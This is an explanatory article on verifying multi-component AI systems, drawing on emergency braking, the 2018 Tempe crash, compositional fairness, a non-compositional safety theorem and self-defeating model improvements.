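# Verification and validation of AI systems built from several components

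## Components, systems and the inference from one to the other

Many AI systems are built from several components. A car that can brake by itself has a camera, a neural network that finds vehicles in the camera's images, a program that decides when to brake, and the brakes. A customer-service assistant may combine several language models with a search tool and a filter on the answers. Verification and validation means collecting evidence that such a system does what it should. Much of that evidence concerns single components, since different teams and suppliers make them and a component is easier to test than a whole system. The hard step is using the test results for each component to support a claim about the whole system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) states that strong benchmark results for one model do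 not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly, and lists combining evidence as an open problem.

### The parts of an emergency brake

Automatic emergency braking is a small AI system built from several components. A sensor, such as a camera or radar, measures the road ahead. A detector uses the measurements to estimate the distance to the vehicle in front, a controller determines from that distance and the car's speed whether to brake, and the brakes slow the car. Each of these is a component, a part of a system with defined inputs and outputs. The detector is usually a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on examples and not from rules a programmer wrote.

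A component's inputs and outputs make up its interface. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for analysing such systems piece by piece, defines an interface by four lists: the inputs a component takes from other components, the outputs it passes to them, the values it senses directly from the environment, and the actions by which it changes the environment. A component may also keep some memory from one moment to the next. Connected components have an interface of their own, so the whole braking system also counts as a component, and engineers can repeat the analysis at any scale.

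A system requirement concerns what the assembled system must do or avoid in the world. One example in United States law is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the road-safety regulator NHTSA issued in 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the standard requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in the same lane at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The first requirement concerns only collisions and sets no score for the detector. It is also hard to meet. In November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, and CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports test results in which systems struggled at high speed and in low light.

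Verification checks that something meets its stated requirement. Validation checks that the requirement and the result serve the real purpose. Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) phrases these as the questions "Did I solve the problem correctly?" and "Did I solve the correct problem?" Emergency braking in trucks shows the difference. Drivers have complained of brakes that fired at the shadow of an overpass or at a guardrail on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, and some false activations brought a truck to a complete stop in its lane. Such a truck could pass verification against a requirement that mentioned only collisions, but it would fail validation because stopping for a shadow can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent.

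Neither definition changes when a system contains AI. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, treats the AI part as one more subsystem, which engineers check together with its interfaces to the rest of the system. However, including AI changes how much such a check can establish.

### Series, parallel and closed loop

Engineers connect components in three basic ways, and an emergency brake uses all of them.

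In a *series* connection, the output of one component is the input of the next, as with a sensor, detector, controller and brakes. If the detector outputs a distance of 80 metres when the true distance is 50, a flawless controller will not brake yet, because braking is not yet needed at 80 metres.

In a *parallel* connection, several components work on the same situation and another component merges their results. The example braking system used by Vin and colleagues has a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system, and takes the median of their three distance readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if the air is free of rain and snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is safe whatever the camera reports, because two of the three readings are within the permitted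 error of the true distance. If the camera's reading is outside that error, it is the highest or lowest of the three, so the median is still an accurate reading. In heavy snow the laser's guarantee no longer applies, so this argument doesn't hold.

In a *closed loop*, the system's actions change the inputs it receives next. Vin and colleagues model this in discrete time steps. At each step, the components read the current state of the environment and their own previous state, then produce an action. A simulator then draws the next state of the environment from a probability distribution that depends on that action. If the car brakes late, for example, the detector's next image shows a nearer and larger vehicle. A test set of recorded road images contains scenes produced by an earlier driver's behaviour, but once the detector helps to drive, its own mistakes affect which scenes it meets.

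### Five premises

People often infer that if every part of a system was validated, the system is valid. This inference is sound in some cases, and one of them shows how much has to be assumed.

Vin and colleagues give their three main components one requirement each: the distance estimate is accurate to within a given error, the controller brakes fully when the estimate falls below a danger threshold, and full braking reduces speed by a given amount. Elementary mechanics can connect these to the system requirement. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at a constant speed of v metres per second. The estimate is never wrong by more than e metres, and the controller orders full braking once the estimate is at or below a threshold T. The brakes respond within τ seconds and then slow the car by at least a metres per second every second. When the true distance has shrunk to T − e, the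 estimate cannot be above T, so the order to brake has gone out by then. The car covers at most vτ metres before the brakes respond and at most v²/2a metres while stopping. It therefore stops at least x metres short of the obstacle whenever

T ≥ x + e + vτ + v²/2a.

At 62 mph, v is 27.7 m/s. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², a delay of 0.3 seconds, an error of 2 metres and a margin of 1 metre, the threshold must be at least 59.3 metres. With that threshold, evidence about the separate parts establishes something about the car because five premises hold.

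1. *The parts' requirements together imply the system requirement.* If they do not, every part can pass and the car can still crash: had nobody set a limit on the brakes' delay, an extra half second at 62 mph would use up 14 metres.
2. *Once connected, each part receives inputs like those it was tested on.* Otherwise the test results describe the part in a situation it is no longer in, as when engineers measured the 2-metre error on sharp images and the car's own camera delivers blurred ones.
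3. *The evidence about the parts can be combined into a bound for the whole.* If it cannot, each figure may be true while no figure for the system follows.
4. *The relevant interactions and environments have been considered.* When something is missing, the argument is correct about a simpler world than the real one; a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane 30 metres ahead was never at 59.3 metres, and the calculation does not cover it.
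5. *Parts and environment stay as they were tested.* If they change, sound evidence goes out of date, because worn tyres reduce the deceleration and a retrained detector has a new and unknown error.

Premise 3 makes no difference if every requirement always holds, since statements that are always true are also true together. It matters when a component meets its requirement only a certain percentage of the time. If a radar and a camera each miss one vehicle in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle in one case in ten thousand. If they miss the same vehicles, both will miss one in a hundred. Testing each sensor separately gives the same results in both situations.

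For learned components, premises 2 and 5 are constantly at risk of failing. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives three causes for the mismatch between training data and later inputs. The training data may cover only some of the operating conditions, the range of environments and inputs for which the system is meant to work. Engineers may have trained on simulated data because real examples of rare dangers are hard to collect. The mix of situations may also shift, so that cases the component handles worse because they were rare in training become common. The system itself can also change. Vin and colleagues point out that even a small change, such as fine-tuning a learned component, can invalidate all previous analysis if engineers have treated the system as one block.

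Engineers had trouble with Premise 4 long before machine learning. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes the standard case from telephone exchanges, in which separate developers wrote call forwarding and call waiting, and the two features conflicted when a call reached a busy line. On a public road, engineers cannot list everything they would need to consider. The National Academies call such settings open worlds, in which a system will meet new kinds of objects even inside its intended operating conditions. A car can carry a novelty detector, but engineers can estimate its accuracy only by assuming that future novelties will resemble known ones, and they cannot test this assumption before deployment.

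### Why a learned part usually has no specification

In ordinary software, premise 1 is manageable because each module can have a specification, a description of its expected inputs, outputs and behaviour. Kästner and colleagues illustrate this with a program that prepares tax returns. One module computes adjusted gross income, another computes deductions, and the last writes the return. For any input, each module's output is right or wrong, and a program that got 98% of returns right would count as faulty. Faults are easy to trace: if the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies with the income module. And if each module is correct for its inputs, a programmer can work out from the specifications alone what the assembled program will do.

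*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates the description of what a task should achieve from the description of how to check a result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. For "Find the vehicles in this image", people can label individual images, but nobody has a rule that defines, in terms of pixels, when an image contains a vehicle. The lack of such a rule is a large part of why engineers use machine learning for this task.

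The National Academies describe a learned component's specification as a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then rests on the hope that the component behaves sensibly between the examples. Engineers in a 2019 survey that Pullum cites named the resulting difficulties: no clear criterion for a correct output, the impossibility of 100% accuracy, and uncertain behaviour on untested inputs. A detector with 99% accuracy is not broken in the way the tax program would be at the same accuracy. But the 99% is an average over a test set, which the stopping distance calculation cannot use.

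Ordinary software differs from this in degree. Kästner and colleagues concede that most real specifications are informal, partial or unwritten, but argue that programmers could in principle supply one when asked, and can settle disputes about blame by doing so. For a detector, part of the specification can be derived from the needs of the rest of the car. Solving the inequality above for the distance error gives the largest error that the rest of the car can tolerate. This sets a requirement on the detector without deriving it from a definition of "vehicle". Engineers call such a requirement, together with the conditions under which it should hold, a contract. Whether the detector meets the contract remains to be shown.

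### Kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a requirement holds either always or with a specified probability and confidence. Methods of gathering evidence differ in how strong a claim they support.

The strongest claim is a *proof for all cases*. Formal verification seeks such a proof mathematically, from a model of the system, a model of its environment and an exact statement of the requirement. A successful proof covers every behaviour that the two models allow, including those no tester would have thought of. In the braking example, Vin and colleagues expect that the controller's requirement may be provable outright, since it does not depend on the environment. Large neural networks are harder to verify. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues estimated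 that one family of methods, which compute approximate bounds, could handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in practical use had millions. They also judged an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice for a system in an uncertain environment. Zheng and colleagues still report severe scaling problems in 2026.

A *probability bound with a confidence level* is a weaker requirement. Bensalem and colleagues write it as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where ε limits how often the system fails and δ limits the chance that lucky test results have made that stated limit wrong. Suppose a braking system completes 299 simulated approaches, drawn independently and at random, without a collision. If its true failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of this result would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. The engineers can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below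 1%. Vin and colleagues write their system requirement in this form: the car must never come closer than x metres to the one in front, in at least y% of cases, with confidence z. These cases come from the distribution the testers sampled, so a bound for a simulated mix of weather and traffic applies to a real road only to the extent that the mix and the simulator resemble it.

The weakest of the three claims is the *absence of counterexamples after a search*. In falsification, an algorithm searches for a situation in which the system violates its requirement. It might, for instance, vary the speed, the light and the other car's position to bring the cars closer to a collision. The algorithm can treat the system as a black box, so the size of the neural network is no obstacle. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes this as giving up formal guarantees in exchange for scalability.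 A single collision refutes a requirement that the car never collides, and gives the engineers a concrete case to repair. A search that finds no violation does not support any estimate of the failure rate, because its trials target likely failures and are not a random sample of driving. So 299 trials of this kind without a failure do not yield the 1% bound, though they may still be more useful to a designer than 299 random drives on empty roads.

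One car will usually need a mixture of evidence: a proof for the controller, track measurements for the brakes, a manufacturer's promise for the radar and simulated drives for the camera. Testing only the complete car would avoid this mixture, but all the tests would have to be repeated after every change.

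## When every part meets its requirement and the whole fails

Premise 1 is that the parts' requirements together imply the system requirement. The stopping-distance calculation met it because the parts' requirements covered every metre the car travels before stopping. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how gaps between requirements arise in a real project, although one part, the human operator, also failed at her task. Two mathematical examples are clearer because no part fails in them.

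### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

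Radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) detected objects, and a perception stage labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". A prediction stage then used the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal based on its label to estimate where it would go. The system usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Finally, a planning stage steered and braked to avoid any predicted path that crossed the car's own. The prediction stage stopped using an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, and this rule turned out to matter a great deal.

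| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
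| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking across the lanes, and a few seconds of recorded positions would have shown her heading into the car's path. But each time the system gave her a new label, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as standing still. When a label lasted a little longer, the system again had some history to use, but it combined this with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or a bicycle, which was to follow the lane, so it predicted a path parallel to the car's. The system did not predict that she would be in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before impact.

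At that point the planner found a route around her to the right. Three tenths of a second later she was fully in the car's path and the route no longer worked. The system now classed the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard was real or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

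After that second, the car was designed to brake if braking within the permitted limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The radar had detected her early enough for the car to stop. The NTSB calculated that the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds on that road, so it could have begun braking as late as 3.5 seconds after the first detection and still stopped in time.

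### The requirements nobody had assigned

The *perception stage* was supposed to detect and label objects. It detected the woman but never labelled her as a pedestrian. It is hard to say whether it failed its requirement, because the NTSB regarded such errors as an expected limitation of a system under development. If these errors are normal, some other part has to tolerate them, but nobody had required the prediction stage to keep working when a label changed.

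The *prediction stage* turned labels and positions into likely paths, but nobody had required it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the system assigned such pedestrians no explicit goal, and could predict their path from their observed speed only while it continually labelled them as pedestrians. Uber knew that people cross roads this way. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that included jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The company had therefore made handling jaywalkers a requirement for the operators but not for the software. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times without exposing this gap.

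The emergency logic was required to avoid braking for false alarms and to brake when that would prevent a collision, but not to reduce the harm from a collision it could no longer prevent. The system also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching maximum braking would take at least 1.4 seconds. Because the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not have reached that maximum in time even without the delay.

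Volvo's factory braking system could detect pedestrians and brake for them, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Nobody had required Uber's system to take over everything the factory system could do. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are favourable estimates because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was at the edge of the 43 mph range in which Volvo's system handled pedestrians. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scene on a closed course with the same model of car, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly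 before hitting it.

The *operator* had to handle whatever the software could not. Uber's procedures told her to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and intervene in emergencies. While the car was moving, she looked down towards her phone, which was playing a television show, 34% of the time, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

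The crash does not cleanly refute the inference that a system will work if every part meets its requirement, because one part, the operator, did not meet hers. But people often fail to meet that requirement. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation very poorly and detect its failures less well when failures are rare. Nobody was assigned to notice during a drive that an operator had stopped watching. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had also begun testing with one operator in each car instead of two.

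Most of Uber's changes after the crash filled these gaps. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, and braked immediately, even if only to soften an impact. Uber raised the limit on the rate at which braking could build up to 20 m/s³, so the car could reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. It moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system had priority, which allowed Volvo's automatic braking to stay enabled. Uber also brought back a second operator and added a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds.

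When Uber simulated the crash with its new software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the woman. But the new software also correctly labelled her as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from the new requirements and how much from better labelling.

### Fair classifiers that are unfair together

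People can argue about which part failed in Tempe. There is no such argument about a case from Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*. They study classifiers that give each person some probability of a good outcome, such as a college place. In their main definition, a classifier is fair if people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar probabilities. For any two people u and v, this means

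|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v),

where p is the probability of the good outcome and D measures how far the two people differ in the relevant respect.

Suppose that D is the difference between two applicants' qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 1. One applicant has a qualification of 0.5 and the other 0.01, so their probabilities of admission may differ by up to 0.49. Two colleges each admit applicants with a probability equal to their qualification. Both colleges are fair, because the gap at each is exactly 0.49.

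Applicants care most about getting into at least one college. If the colleges decide independently, the first applicant's chance of this is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the second's is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The gap has grown to 0.73, well above the permitted 0.49. An auditor who inspected each college separately would find both fair, but the admissions system as a whole is unfair by the same definition.

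A little algebra shows when this happens. With two identical colleges, the gap in the chance of at least one place is

(p(u) − p(v)) × (2 − p(u) − p(v)).

The second factor is greater than 1 whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1, and the gap then widens. In the example, the factor is 1.49. With more colleges, the gap eventually closes again because everyone's chance of at least one place approaches certainty. But for applicants with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the gap stays above the permitted 0.4 for any number of colleges from two to eight.

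Components that are each fair can also produce an unfair result when they compete. For example, a job advertiser and a seller of household goods might compete for the only advertising space on a web page, which is shown to two people equally qualified for the job. The job advertiser bids for each person with probability 0.5, which is fair. The seller bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, which is also fair if their interest in household goods differs by that much. If the seller wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Dwork and Ilvento proved that under any rule for settling competing bids, some pair of fair advertisers will produce an unfair result. They also cite an empirical study by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which career advertisements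 meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers were competing for the attention of certain groups.

In both cases the auditor has checked a property of the parts that does not imply the same property of the whole. Whether the whole is fair also depends on the definition of fairness. Suppose half of group A has a 100% chance of success on each application and the other half 50%, while everyone in group B has 75%. The groups have equal averages. After two independent applications, the average chance of at least one success is 0.875 in group A and 0.9375 in group B, so the groups are no longer equal. But no two people's chances differ by more than they did before, so the combination still satisfies the definition of fairness that compares individuals.

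### The theorem that safety is non-compositional

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar result about what systems can do. A property is compositional if a combination has it whenever each part does. In Spera's model, a *capability* is something a system can do, such as searching a database or sending a message, and having some capabilities makes others available. This dependency is *conjunctive* if it requires several capabilities at once, so that a system missing any one of them does not gain the new capability.

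The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything a system can reach from it by applying the dependencies repeatedly until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no capability that the designers have listed as forbidden.

Three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, are enough to prove the theorem. Capability f is forbidden, and the only dependency is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. For instance, u₁ could be reading customers' private records, u₂ sending messages outside the company, and f leaking the records. An agent with only u₁ is safe because the dependency also needs u₂, so the agent's closure is just {u₁}. A second agent with only u₂ is safe for the same reason. Together the two agents have {u₁, u₂}, whose closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, so the pair is unsafe.

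The conjunctive dependency is essential. If every capability needed only one other, each chain of dependencies would start from a single capability that one of the two agents already had, so any capability the pair could reach would also be reachable by one agent alone.

Spera concedes that the mathematical idea is not new. Logicians have long known the same effect, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless-looking permissions. Spera states the idea precisely for AI agents and examines how often the condition for it occurs. Of 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one conjunctive dependency. The condition is therefore common, but most new capabilities that arise this way are harmless and intended, so the figure is not a count of unsafe combinations. In Spera's example, a travel agent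 needs both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group. They proved that even when memory and running time are bounded, deciding whether an agent is safe is possible in principle but intractable. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) applies the claim about groups to language models.

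### Where safety does compose

The theorem establishes that some safe sets have an unsafe union, which rules out a guarantee that covers every combination. It does not establish that any particular combination is unsafe, or that nobody can ever infer a system's safety from facts about its parts.

Spera draws a stronger conclusion, that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee for the system "regardless of how carefully those components are designed". This is true if each component is checked only for whether it can reach a forbidden capability by itself. But that check just applies the system requirement to each part separately. A designer who knows that u₁ and u₂ together give f can set a different requirement for the parts, for example that no agent in this group may send messages outside the company. If each agent then passes its own test, it follows that the group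 cannot leak the records. In the braking example, engineers likewise derived the requirements on the detector, controller and brakes from the stopping distance. Engineers use the term *refinement* for the relation between requirements that makes this inference valid.

Spera replies that such methods check a fixed combination against a property chosen in advance, whereas agents may gain tools and partners after deployment. Designers can use the model to check a fixed group with a known list of dependencies quickly, by pooling the agents' capabilities and computing the closure. The disagreement is therefore over premises 4 and 5, whether the designers know the full list and whether the group stays the same. In Tempe, no list of hazards included the combination of an unstable label and a rule that ignored earlier positions.

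Some properties come with a general rule for combining them. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of an analysis: adding or removing that person may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Dwork and Ilvento contrast it with fairness, because two analyses with ε values of 0.1 and 0.2 always satisfy a combined ε of 0.3, even if the analysts never coordinated. The guarantee weakens as analyses accumulate, however. After 100 analyses with an ε of 0.1 each, the combined ε is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and gives almost no protection.

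Combining fair components can preserve fairness under extra conditions. If everyone has at least a 50% chance at each college, adding another fair college keeps the chance of getting into at least one fair. For example, if two applicants have chances of 0.9 and 0.5 at each college, their chances differ by 0.4 with one college and by 0.24 with two. Changing the architecture can also help. In the advertising example, the platform could first pick one of the two advertisers at random and then let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. With equal odds, each person would see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. Dwork and Ilvento proved that this method preserves fairness without any change to the advertisers' classifiers, but the platform shows fewer advertisements.

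Spera's model also has a rule that removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves a safe set. The rule doesn't account for parts that prevent harm, because the model tracks only the ability to reach something forbidden. Before the Tempe crash, Uber disabled the factory automatic emergency braking on its test cars and removed the second operator, and each change made the cars less safe.

### Feature interaction

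Software engineers have long used the term *feature interaction* for failures of this kind, such as the clash between call forwarding and call waiting. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) groups today's failures with these and with the "architectural mismatch" studied in the 1990s, in which components that work on their own behave incompatibly once connected.

Kästner and colleagues give an example from the blogging software WordPress. One add-on replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report. Another turns the characters ":]" into a smiling face. Each works on its own, but if the second add-on runs first, it converts the last two characters of the weather tag, and the weather add-on finds nothing to replace. Running the add-ons in the other order solves the problem, but someone has to notice the conflict first, and thirty add-ons form 435 pairs and more than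 a billion possible combinations.

A better specification for each add-on would not help much. If each one could assume that it receives the author's original text, nobody could use two of them together. If each had to allow for any earlier change to the text, its developer could promise almost nothing about the result. Specifying physical devices is harder still. In a house with automatic heating, fans and windows, the devices affect one another through the air, so fully specifying one device's effect on the temperature would require a model of the airflow and all the other devices.

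The conflict between the two braking systems in Tempe is a standard feature interaction. Each system worked on its own, but the two competed for the same radio frequencies and the same brakes. The engineers noticed the conflict and resolved it by switching one system off. Kästner and colleagues describe two less drastic remedies. Designers can isolate components so that they affect one another only through a few controlled channels. They can also decide in advance how the system will resolve unforeseen conflicts. For example, if several components propose different speeds, the car can always adopt the lowest.

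The failure between labelling and prediction fits the older idea of feature interaction less well. There, each feature does what its developers intended, and the fault lies in the combination. A learned component makes some errors even when it works alone, and without a specification, engineers cannot say exactly how much of a failure comes from interaction and how much from ordinary error. They also cannot compare specifications for overlaps, which is one of the main ways to find interactions before a system runs.

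Isolation and rules for settling conflicts carry over better to learned components, since these usually exchange only limited messages, such as a label or a distance, and designers often merge their outputs in a separate step. But a limited message can leave out what the next component needs. In Uber's system, the prediction stage had no earlier positions for an object after its label changed, so a woman crossing the road could appear to be standing still.

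## When improving one learned part makes the system worse

Premise 2 is that each part, once connected, receives inputs like those it was tested on. When one learned part feeds another, the second receives the first's outputs, including its mistakes. Improving the first part therefore changes the second part's inputs, and the second part may handle the new ones less well. This dependence of one learned part's performance on the particular errors of another is called *entanglement*. It can cause *non-monotonic error*, in which a part's output gets better but the system's output gets worse. Ordinary software has a milder version of the problem. As Kästner and colleagues point out, fixing one module may expose a fault in another, but that fault was already there.

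### The teddy bear with glasses

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector draws on a vocabulary of 1,000 words to list those that fit the image, and gives each a score. A language model, far simpler than today's and with no access to the image, uses the list to generate the 500 most likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one.

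For one photograph, the system described a blender sitting on a cake, although there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. All three components were partly at fault, so the designers could not tell from the failure which one to improve.

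Nushi and colleagues therefore measured what each improvement would achieve before anyone built it. They paid online workers to correct a component's output by hand, fed the corrected output back into the system, and had workers rate the final captions. The workers added and removed words in the detector's list, deleted captions that were nonsensical or badly phrased, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The results for 1,000 images were:

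| What the workers corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Fixing the detector, language model and reranker raised the starting figure by 18%, 3% and 27% respectively. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. But even a perfect reranker is limited to the captions it receives, and only 80.8% of images had a satisfactory one in the top ten. Fixing all three components raised the result above 80.8% because the detector and language model fixes gave the reranker better captions.

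Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, and correcting both objects and activities helped less than correcting objects alone. These differences, 7 and 11 images in 1,000, could be due to chance. Individual captions are better evidence of non-monotonic error. When the language model received the right activity, it sometimes failed to use it in a sensible sentence and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

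In another photograph, a teddy bear wore glasses. The detector's list was teddy (0.92), computer (0.91), bear (0.90), wearing (0.87), keyboard (0.84) and glasses (0.63), and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on a computer. There was no computer, so the corrected list left that word out and gave every other word a score of 1. The new caption described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear, but there was no person in the photograph. The language model gave a bear wearing glasses a low probability, so it added a person who could plausibly wear them. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the higher score for "glasses" made the system choose a caption that mentioned them. If so, the detector's original low score for "glasses" had kept the language model from trying to describe a bear wearing them, which it did badly.

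### Why retraining may not help

Nobody retrained the language model or the reranker on the corrected word lists, and they might have adapted. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied whether retraining is enough. They consider an upstream model v, whose outputs a downstream model w uses. An update from v to v′ is a *self-defeating improvement* if v′ does better than v on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse even after engineers retrain it on the new outputs:

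ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v), but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w).

Here ℓ is a model's error on its own fixed test, and w′ is the retrained downstream model. To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues compare the downstream model's expected error, or risk, with that of the best possible predictor. They split the difference into three terms:

excess downstream risk = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

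An invented example shows how each term can grow. A machine runs at 10, 20 or 30 degrees, equally often. 20 degrees is normal, and the other two temperatures are faults. One learned model estimates the temperature from a camera image, and a second learns from these estimates when to sound an alarm.

*Upstream error* is the error that remains even if the downstream model makes the best possible use of its inputs. Suppose the old estimator always reads 4 degrees too high. The new one reads 10 correctly but outputs 25 for both 20 and 30. Its average error is lower, at 3.3 degrees, but no alarm rule can use its output to tell normal running from overheating. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that becomes better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, so a downstream model can no longer identify dog breeds.

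*Approximation error* comes from restricting the downstream model to a certain kind of rule. Suppose the alarm can only compare the estimate with a single threshold, and the old estimator mistakes 30 degrees for 10. An alarm that sounds below 15 is always right. With a perfect estimator, the estimates for the faults lie on both sides of the normal temperature, so any single threshold is wrong at least a third of the time.

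*Estimation error* comes from learning from a limited sample. Suppose the alarm can now use two thresholds, which is enough for a perfect rule, but its training data come from days when the machine never reached 30 degrees. With either estimator, the alarm learns to sound below 15 degrees. If the machine later has a fault at 30 degrees, the alarm sounds with the old estimator, which reports 10, but stays silent with the perfect one, which reports 30.

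When a system has two upstream models, the best version of one depends on the other, and a poor match between them causes part of the upstream error. Suppose a car averages two distance estimates. Each has errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres, but the errors are always equal and opposite, so the average is exact. Engineers then replace one estimator with a better model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre but are unrelated to the other's. Even the best weighted average now has errors with a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres. An update can also do harm by making one upstream model repeat the other's predictions, because the downstream model then loses a second source of information.

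### Better depth estimates, worse detection

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side photograph the road. An upstream model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the two images. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the system turns the estimates into a three-dimensional map of points. Separate downstream models use this map to detect cars and pedestrians.

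The researchers trained the old upstream model to minimise errors in distance and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. On the upstream test, which measured disparity, the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The table gives the average precision of two detector designs. This score, out of 100, falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The last column shows the scores when the detectors received the true disparities.

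| Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth hardly changed, but that detector's score on a second measure, based on positions seen from above, fell from 50.49 to 48.29. Using the true disparities raised every score a great deal, so accurate depth does help these detectors.

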